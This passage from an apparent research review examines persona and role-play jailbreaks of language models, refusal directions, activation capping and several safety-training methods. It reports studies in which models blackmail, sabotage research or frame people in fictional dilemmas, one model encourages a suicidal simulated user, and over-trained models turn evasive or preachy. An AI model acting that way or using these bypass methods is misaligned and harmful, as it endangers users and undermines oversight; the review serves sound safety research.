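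Both SFT and reinforcement learning raised $C$, so short prompts became less likely to work, but neither lowered $k$. Training that included examples of these long prompts with harmless answers had the same result, which rules out the simplest form of the missing-data explanation. Anil and colleagues concluded that more training of these kinds wouldn't protect a model at every prompt length.

A higher starting point can still help a lot. If $K$ is zero and $k$ is 0.25, for example, a 20% rise in $C$ roughly doubles the prompt length an attacker needs. The training delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. It matters for the Waluigi argument that $k$ didn't rise either. Both $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly a model responds to more text, though they aren't the same quantity because the curves have different shapes. Safety training seems to have left the model's response to more text unchanged.

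Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, separated the starting weight from the response to the prompt more directly. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Their formula assumes that a model weighs up possible tasks as an ideal reasoner would. With a good and a bad behavior, the log-odds of the bad one after $n$ examples of it are

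$$\log\frac{\rho_{\text{bad}}}{\rho_{\text{good}}} + n\,E\,\log\frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}}}$$

The $\rho$ terms are the starting weights, the $p$ terms are the probabilities of an example under each behavior, and $E$ is how much the model learns from one example. This is the same straight line as before, where $b$ is everything after $n$.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on one source alone. Modest fine-tuning sharply changed how much weight the models initially gave each source, but not what they had learned about it. Further fine-tuning suppressed the other four sources, though larger models needed more of it.

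They then compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's post-training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior ($a$), but had barely changed how readily the model could learn it from the prompt ($b$). This is evidence that post-training leaves a bad character in place but doesn't make that character more responsive to prompts.

None of the three studies tested personas or stories in the usual sense. The two that compared Llama models can't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT, but Anil and colleagues tracked reinforcement learning separately and found the same pattern as for SFT.

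### A theorem in which the opposite must grow

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive something closer to the original claim. They replace the mixture with a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the components' probabilities for each outcome $o$ after raising each to the power of its weight $w_i$:

$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}$$

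A mixture in effect generates the whole text from one component. In a pool, every component affects the probability of each word, and a component that gives a word almost no probability can nearly rule it out.

Suppose training raises the luigi component's weight but must keep the model's overall behavior close to what it was. Then something has to cancel most of the luigi's influence. One way is to raise the weight of the waluigi, which pulls in the opposite direction.

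For example, suppose the luigi's weight rises by 0.1. By itself, this would move the model's log-probabilities by 0.1 units, but the limit allows only 0.04. If a unit of waluigi weight moves them half as far in the opposite direction as a unit of luigi weight does, the waluigi's weight has to rise by at least 0.12 to cancel the remaining 0.06.

The theorem also allows the waluigi to rise by less than 0.12, or not at all. The weights must sum to one, so if the luigi and waluigi both rise, other components must lose a combined 0.22. If some of that loss comes from components that resemble the luigi, it cancels part of the luigi's gain, and the waluigi doesn't have to cancel all of it. The waluigi must rise by the full 0.12 only if the lost weight comes from components that are neutral towards the luigi.

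Lee and colleagues compare the limit on change to the KL penalty in preference training, which also keeps a model near its starting point. The comparison suggests a risk if a developer adds a strong new character under a very tight penalty. However, preference training is meant to change behavior. If the model can change as much as its new character implies, none of that change has to be cancelled, and the theorem no longer requires a waluigi.

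They also prove that, for the same small budget of change, bringing out the bad character and then suppressing it reduces bad behavior more than strengthening the good character alone. This resembles training on framed harmful requests, which draws out failures in order to correct them. The result would make the Waluigi effect a reason to change the kind of safety training, not to do less of it.

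The researchers describe all this as a theoretical baseline. The components are mathematical parts of a probability distribution, and the proofs don't show that any real model contains a part people would recognize as a waluigi.

### What existing tests say about the prediction

If pretrained models already contain both characters, safety training can't be what creates the bad one. Wolf and colleagues provide some evidence that they do contain both. They used a simple classifier on the internal activations of LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model, to separate desirable statements from undesirable ones, with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviors. The classifier may have picked up differences in wording as well as in values, but the distinction between good and bad was present without safety training.

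West and Aydin could reply that training makes the distinction sharper or gives it more control over the model's behavior. Researchers can check this by measuring persona directions inside models before and after training. They can also test whether persona attacks work better after training for harmlessness or good character, as they should if the reply is right.

The closest tests so far mostly contradict this argument. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that adding refusals of plain harmful requests was enough to make persona templates less successful. Pang and colleagues trained a kind, honest character into six models, which is almost exactly the training that should backfire if the Waluigi argument is right, yet none became more vulnerable to persona templates.

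Both of those experiments used SFT, and their templates evoked a generally unrestrained character, which may not be the exact opposite of the trained character. The opposite of a kind, cautious assistant might be cruel, reckless or indifferent, so a test that tries only one of these could miss the effect.

The clearest drops in persona refusals came from training that had aims other than harmlessness. DPO weakened Tülu 3's refusals when the judge rated helpfulness and honesty but not harmlessness, and Nemotron lost persona refusals after further RLHF for helpfulness. These cases fit Ackles and Whitson's argument about approval better than they fit the Waluigi effect, because the models had learned to give answers that a judge would like, rather than receiving more harmlessness training that then backfired.

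*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tests a related assumption, that traits lie on well-defined axes and training can move a model in either direction along them. The study trained models towards one trait and measured the effect on others. Models did move along axes that partly resemble human personality traits, but much of the change didn't depend on which trait was the target. After SFT, general drift alone predicted the changes in other traits with a correlation of 0.58.

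The side effects were also only partly symmetric. For GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the change in trait B after training on trait A had a correlation of 0.56 with the change in A after training on B. For SFT, the correlation was only 0.18. These effects should be easier to predict if a trained model's character were as simple as a row of switches. The study measured the traits that training produced, but not how easily a prompt could reverse them.

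The mixture assumption also has problems. Anyone can write a model's output as a mixture by dividing its training sources into good and bad ones. But the theorem also requires that the ill-behaved part start with a weight above zero, stay bad after every possible prompt, and remain distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of the theorem holds if the difference between the parts shrinks slowly, but it is still unknown whether real models divide up this way.

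Chat models can also learn that a user's villainous message reveals little about how the assistant will reply, because markers show which words came from the user. Training on framed harmful requests paired with good answers should teach them this. The formula treats villainous text as evidence that a villain is writing, so learning this would lower $b$ for similar framings. The success of WildJailbreak's framed examples against unfamiliar personas fits this explanation. But Anil and colleagues found no such change in slope when they trained on the long prompts they were studying, so this may be easier to learn for some framings than for others.

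Researchers could test the Waluigi prediction by prompting each checkpoint of a model with personas of several lengths, and with neutral text of the same lengths as a control. If harmlessness training lowers attack success for plain requests but makes it rise faster as the persona gets longer, and longer neutral text has no such effect, the training has raised $b$. This makes the model more exploitable only if the curves before and after training cross at a length that attackers can use.

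## What role-play changes inside the model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can measure how its internal computations differ between refusing a harmful request and granting it in character. They have found that role-play moves a model away from its usual state as an assistant, and that it can weaken refusal while leaving the model's recognition of harm largely intact. Few of these studies compare a model before and after preference training, so they are better evidence of how a persona gets past a refusal than of what more training would do.

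### Activations and directions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful prompts tend to lie on one side of harmless ones, the line from one group to the other is a direction that tracks harmfulness. Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting averages:

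$$v = \bar{h}_{A} - \bar{h}_{B}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{A}$ is the average activation for prompts with some property and $\bar{h}_{B}$ is the average for prompts without it. Researchers can measure how far a new prompt's activation lies along $v$. They can also steer the model, which means adding $v$ to its activations while it writes, to test whether the direction affects behavior or only accompanies it. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

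Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and used the vectors to detect changes in a model's character after fine-tuning. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters.

### The Assistant Axis

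Lu and colleagues had three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role. An AI judge picked out the answers where the model had actually taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to locate each role in the model's activation space.

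Only 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters, and the most important direction was almost the same in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lay at one end of that direction, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' default answers were almost as far as possible toward the consultant end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average for default answers minus the average for all fully played characters.

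Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Gemma's base model processed the chat model's answers, its main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently builds the Assistant from helpful human characters the model has already learned, and later adds the idea of being an AI.

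The researchers studied persona jailbreaks using 1,100 prompts from Shah and colleagues' collection. Depending on the model, these prompts got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much rarer. In most of the safer answers, the model still engaged with the question but turned it to something harmless instead of refusing.

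Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts harmful answers, though. In another test, a model took a role, answered an unrelated question, and then received a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often its second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

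### Drift in conversation, and a limit on it

Models can also move along the axis when nobody is trying to jailbreak them. Lu and colleagues had AI-simulated users hold conversations of up to 15 turns with models. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Some of these conversations ended badly, including one in which Llama encouraged a simulated user who was hinting at suicide.

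The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. The models therefore seem to have responded mainly to the current message, rather than continuing in the direction of earlier turns. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information. After several ordinary how-to questions, it had moved back to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. This counts against Nardo's suggestion that a model can't return from a bad character.

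*ContextEcho* (2026) reports more drift in coding than Lu and colleagues found. It tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and scored their answers, not their activations. Some models drifted substantially and others hardly at all, and neither model family nor level of reasoning predicted how much a model drifted.

Lu and colleagues then tried to limit the movement with a method called activation capping. It changes an activation $h$ only if its position on the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

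$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along it. If $\tau$ is 10, an activation at 4 moves to 10, and one at 12 stays at 12. The researchers set $\tau$ near the typical value for the Assistant's answers and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

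With the cap, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the starting rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks must still have worked. The researchers chose the cap's settings using these same tests, so it might do slightly worse on new prompts.

None of the four ability tests measured fiction writing. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant persona, so a cap meant to limit harmful personas could also make a fictional narrator's voice less distinctive.

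Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to the Assistant's region but ties it there only loosely. This loose tie is a third explanation of role-play jailbreaks, alongside competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The evidence comes from mid-sized, non-reasoning models, and the axis is only one simple measure of what makes up the Assistant.

### Personas keep more of the Assistant than story characters do

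In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared personas with characters in stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, many with a recognisable meaning. Gemma 3 4B answered emotional messages as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and it also wrote short stories.

The personas kept much of the Assistant's character. One feature, which makes the model validate a user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the default Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. In stories, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active at most 2.2% of the time, with one exception. Personas and stories shared a set of features for immersed writing. One of these was active in 7.7% of ordinary Assistant samples, over 90% of samples for each persona,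 and every story that the user asked for. The researchers confirmed the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

A persona prompt may therefore add a character to the Assistant, while a story leaves out most of the Assistant. If refusal depends on the Assistant's own features, it should carry over to personas better than to stories. This is a guess, because Danilov and colleagues studied emotional messages rather than harmful requests, but it is a good reason to measure the two framings separately.

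### Recognising harm without refusing

To check whether a model in character still recognises harm, researchers first had to separate refusal from harm inside the model.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. The Gemma and Llama models had gone through preference training, while the Qwen and Yi models had gone through only fine-tuning. Both groups had such a direction, so preference training doesn't explain why refusal is this fragile.

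*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that refusal has one universal direction. It identifies distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether the refusal direction also represents harm. They measured activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that introduce the model's answer. When a model accepted an undisguised harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepts. They report that the directions for harmfulness and refusal barely overlapped, with a cosine similarity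 of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

The strongest evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* comes from asking a model whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no. Jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harmfulness signal.

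*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* applies this approach to role-play. In four chat models, its wrappers reduced refusals from between 41.0% and 99.4% to at most 10.4%. To follow the harm signal, the researchers took the difference in activations between harmful and matching harmless requests. They then compared that difference inside a wrapper, $\delta$, with the same difference for plain requests, $r$:

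$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}$$

A score of 1 means the signal is as strong as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means it is gone. When a wrapper stopped the model from refusing, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Most wrapped prompts also lacked a short system message that the plain ones had, which could have affected the results, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

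Reversing the change just before the answer restored refusals, so these activations influence whether the model refuses. But the corrections weren't selective, and one also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

The persona was the least important part of the wrappers. Adding it to a wrapper that already had a scenario and instructions about the answer raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points on average, while adding the instructions to the scenario alone raised it by 53.7. This supports the competing-objectives explanation, but these wrappers used professional settings, such as academic or military analysis, and a villain's persona might matter more.

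Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *HARC* that different attacks suppress different signals inside the model. The "Do Anything Now" persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal returned while the models were writing their harmful answers, though less strongly for the code disguise. The refusal signal also returned for the persona and the rewordings, but too late to change the answer.

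So the simplest kind of mismatched generalization, where the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful, fits code disguises better than personas. A subtler kind could still explain personas: safety training may have taught the model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful only when the prompt resembles the training data. On that view, nothing has to outweigh the harm for the model to comply, because it never learned to refuse harmful requests inside a role.

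Training can strengthen that connection. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful prompts activated both signals together. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and over-refusal also fell. The method also trains the model to write refusals, so the stronger connection may not explain the whole improvement.

### What stronger safety training changes

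In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of safety training in a tiny model with about 3 million parameters. They used an artificial language in which each prompt combined tasks with a subject. A task could be safe with one subject and unsafe with another, just as "design" is safe with a bicycle and unsafe with a bomb. The model learned to output a blank token for unsafe combinations.

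The researchers compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which trains directly against the unsafe answers, each at two learning rates. The table shows how accurately the model carried out unsafe instructions, so a lower score is safer.

| Method and learning rate | Plain | Combined with a safe task | Mixed subject matter | Unfamiliar task symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, low | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
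| SFT, high | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO, low | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| DPO, high | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning, low | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Unlearning, high | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

These figures probably show how well each model continued an unsafe answer when the test supplied the earlier part of it. They can't show how often the models complied when writing the whole answer themselves, because all six also scored at least 99.6% for giving the blank answer to plain unsafe prompts.

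Whether stronger training helped with disguised prompts depended on how the training was strengthened. Replacing SFT with DPO or unlearning lowered every score. Raising the learning rate within DPO or unlearning lowered the first two scores but raised the last two by 2.5 to 6.2 points, more than chance in the choice of 1,000 test prompts would explain. The model became safer on plain requests and slightly less safe on some disguised ones. This is only weak evidence about real chat models, because it comes from a toy model and from attacks that already worked more than 92% of the time.

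Jain and colleagues also measured whether the activations $a$ for a prompt lay closer to the average for safe prompts, $\mu_S$, or for unsafe ones, $\mu_U$:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U\rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S\rVert$$

This measure is positive for prompts that look safe and negative for prompts that look unsafe. Safety training separated the two groups, and stronger training separated them further. The resulting weight changes acted mainly on unsafe prompts and barely affected safe ones. Disguised prompts that succeeded had activations similar to those of safe prompts, so the weight changes barely affected them either. The safe and unsafe groups also separated in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models.

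This supports mismatched generalization, because the training works only on prompts that activate it. It is also compatible with the evidence that models still recognise harm under a persona, because Jain and colleagues measured $\tau$ where the model was producing its answer. Zhao and colleagues had found that accepted harmful requests look like accepted harmless ones at that point, even when the model had represented the harm earlier.

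Jain and colleagues made a model more resistant to jailbreaks without a new kind of training, by extending the weight change from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further in the same direction. The model still followed safe instructions.

The best evidence on preference training in a full-sized model comes from Olmo 3 7B. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace tracked the model's harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints. The directions shifted most between the base model and SFT, then changed little through DPO and the final model. Over those last stages, Olmo 3 Instruct became less likely to refuse persona prompts. It probably refused less because its representation of harm had less influence on its answers, not because that representation changed. This inference combines two separate sets of tests, and Maruyama and Pace didn't use persona prompts.

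DPO also doesn't seem to have made Olmo 3 generally easier to push into a character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports how much steering with persona vectors changed the traits in the model's answers. The effect was smaller after DPO than after SFT in three of four comparisons (in one, 17.2 points instead of 32.3) and larger in the fourth.

### Safety in the first few words

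A model that recognises harm again while it is answering could in principle stop, but it often doesn't. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) helps to explain why. The paper studied base and chat versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, which it calls shallow safety alignment. This supports the competing objectives explanation, because a model that opens its answer in a persona's words can get past those tokens without refusing.

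A model that has begun a harmful answer still has the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of harm shows most clearly at the markers that open the assistant's turn. Inserting those markers partway through a harmful answer gave a clearer signal the further the answer had gone.

Preference training can also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models were also more resistant when an attacker had supplied the start of the answer, which is similar to what a persona with a fixed opening does.

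### Compliance without leaving the Assistant

If the third explanation, a loosely tied Assistant, is right, a model stops refusing because it has moved away from the Assistant. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) complicates this explanation. Zhong and Li built a direction for a compliant persona, one that gives users what they ask for without warnings, and steered two models along it. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. More than half of Llama's steered answers were incoherent or gave only part of what the user asked for, so the steering damaged the model as well as making it comply.

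Zhong and Li steered Llama by adding the compliant direction at one layer. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. This is better evidence than the 96.8% they emphasise, because they got that figure by removing the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which simply undid the steering.

The compliant direction was almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. So a model can stop refusing without moving far from the Assistant, by becoming an assistant that does whatever it is told. This is more like the result of rewarding helpfulness too much in training than like a model adopting a different character. But Zhong and Li used steering, and a persona written in a prompt may not have the same effect.

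The relation between personas and refusal also depends on the network's design. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a role-play wrapper adds a persona component to the activations. This component pointed partly in the same direction as refusal in transformers, the design behind most chat models, but partly against it in non-transformer models. In one test, strengthening refusal left 38.0% of role-play attacks working, and also suppressing the persona component reduced this to 17.5%.

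Persona refusals could therefore disappear during preference training, as Tülu 3's and Nemotron's did, either because training loosens the model's tie to the Assistant or because it makes the Assistant itself more compliant. In the first case, the same persona prompt should move the later checkpoint further from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis than it moves the earlier one. In the second, the later checkpoint could stay near that end and still answer.

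## Training on written principles and on character

Most safety training shows a model how to handle particular requests. A developer can also write down the reasons for a rule, or the character the model should have, and train on those. Developers hope the model will then apply the same reasons inside a persona or story that no training example covered. In the few experiments that compare the two approaches, training on reasons or character has usually generalized better than training only on examples of correct behavior. But most of those experiments didn't test harmful requests in role-play. The closest test is of Pang and colleagues' safe role, which protected most base models from persona templates better than plain refusals did, but didn't help finished chat models.

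### The two phases of Constitutional AI

Anthropic's 2022 experiment was the first large attempt to train harmlessness from written principles. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 harmful prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle picked at random from a list of 16. The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes.

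The models' criticisms of their own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first, and using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores. So the improvement in this phase probably didn't depend on careful reasoning about the principles.

In the second phase, the researchers recorded the probability the AI judge assigned to each answer being better, and mixed its comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

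After the first phase, the model was still more harmful than one trained with RLHF on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The second phase, preference training, made it less harmful than the RLHF model and so accounts for the method's advantage. But the model never saw the principles during either phase of its own training. They only determined which answers it imitated and which scored well, so it had to infer the rules from examples, as in ordinary RLHF.

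### More steps of the same training

The experiment also tested the simplest form of more preference training, which is training for longer. Bai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 64 harmful prompts at several points in training, and another model predicted how harmful a crowdworker would find each answer. As training continued, answers became more harmful under RLHF for helpfulness alone, but less harmful under Constitutional AI and under RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

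Late in training, the model trained with RLHF on both goals improved on the first measure, but its harmlessness score on a second measure fell. For the second measure, crowdworkers compared its answers with other models' answers and were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The researchers suspect that the score fell because the model was becoming more evasive, since the workers who supplied its training comparisons had received no such instruction.

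Models over-trained with Constitutional AI responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and trained on the judge's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing choices. Both changes seemed to help when they read the answers.

None of the main results separates framed requests from direct ones. The human-written prompts came from the red-team collection that Ganguli and colleagues described, which lacked the role-play attacks that had worked for Anthropic's researchers. Bai and colleagues named robustness to red teaming as a remaining problem. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of principles and labels changes what extra training does, but it provides almost no evidence about personas.

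### Writing a character and training it in

Bai and colleagues expected that their method could also change a model's personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried this with 11 characters on three finished chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The characters included a sarcastic assistant, a loving one, one devoted to humanity's flourishing, and a saboteur that hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

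For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character. The model they were training answered the same prompts in its usual voice. The researchers then used DPO to make the in-character answers more likely than the usual ones.

Next, the model generated 10,000 letters, diary entries and other reflections about itself, along with 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on this text, which added details of the character that the original statements didn't mention.

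To test how well the characters persisted, they asked each model 500 ordinary questions and added an instruction to stop role-playing, in eight wordings. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had produced each answer. When only a system prompt had set the character, models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering the model's activations preserved the character much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training did best on average across the three models, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

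A second test started each conversation with an answer from the original model, in its ordinary voice, and then had the trained model give the next answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for that second answer, where 1 would mean the classifier always identified the right character. The last two columns show how often an AI judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of a prompted or steered model.

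| Model | In character: DPO only | In character: full method | More coherent than system prompt | More coherent than steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% | 82.1% |

Models trained only with DPO reverted to the ordinary assistant persona more often, so their character depended more on the text already in the conversation. Fine-tuning on the model's own reflections reduced this dependence. A similar step might help a model keep a safe character when a conversation opens in a different character's voice, as many role-play jailbreaks do, but this experiment included no harmful requests.

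Persistence also has drawbacks. Several of the eight instructions only asked for a neutral or natural tone, which a user might reasonably want. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic after such an instruction passes the test but ignores the user's request, and a model that keeps its own character this firmly could be bad at playing other roles. The scores are also averages over all 11 characters, including the saboteur. The method seems to make any character harder to dislodge, so its safety depends on which character the developer chose.

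According to the Waluigi argument, training a good character makes its opposite easier to evoke. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told a model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which, then had an AI judge infer the choice. Training on the loving or flourishing character made models choose traits such as arrogance less often, although the written statements described only the behavior the researchers wanted. The opposite traits didn't grow alongside the good ones, but this doesn't refute the argument, because making a model less likely to choose a trait by default is different from making the trait harder to evoke with a prompt.

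### Reasoning over the text of the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training that teaches a model the rules directly, whereas Constitutional AI leaves the model to infer them from examples. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave the model prompts together with the relevant safety policies and collected the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model, also given the policies, filtered out the poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

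OpenAI compared the resulting o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the three matched o1 at both resisting jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a public test, and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest, so over-refusal can't explain the gain. OpenAI also reports that the safety training generalized strongly to situations outside the training data. However, o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, and the jailbreak score doesn't separate role-play from other attacks.

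The results of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attack are less favorable. Within 20 attempts, it worked on most requests to o1-mini and o1-preview, often after the possible harm had come up in the models' reasoning. Both models belong to the series that OpenAI says it trained this way, though they were released before the version in its comparison.

Applying the rules to a draft answer as well as to the request may help, as it did for Cao and colleagues. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in reasoning models to their base models and uses this attribution to improve safety at inference time.

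### Reasons compared with behavior

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of reasons and behavior. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it was working towards a goal and could achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different data and measured how often each took the unethical option.

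| Training data | Tokens | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines the bad option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines and discusses its values | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The AI declined the bad option in every example in the second and third rows, but the examples in which it also discussed its values worked far better. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The discussion of values appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.

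But the two sets probably differed in more than their reasons. To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and let humans make the final decision, and removed those instructions before training. The quality of the answers also mattered in the advice data. As a last step in producing these data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the training data were made without that step, the model took the bad option 19% of the time.

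Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing training examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. The resulting set worked even worse than the one that brought the rate down to 15%. The researchers believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations. More optimization against that model would presumably not have fixed the problem.

These dilemmas aren't jailbreaks, because no user is trying to get forbidden help, but they do resemble role-play. The researchers think that where safety training has gaps, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in fiction. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behavior seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character, roughly as the work on the Assistant Axis would suggest.

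Anthropic tried to change what a model expects of AIs in general by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and invented stories about well-behaved AIs, before the usual fine-tuning. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. If a model falls back on its general idea of an AI when it leaves the Claude character, better stories should make that fallback safer. The training could therefore plausibly protect a model under unfamiliar personas, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test it with persona jailbreaks.

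Even after this training, models did not fully treat the Claude character as themselves. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

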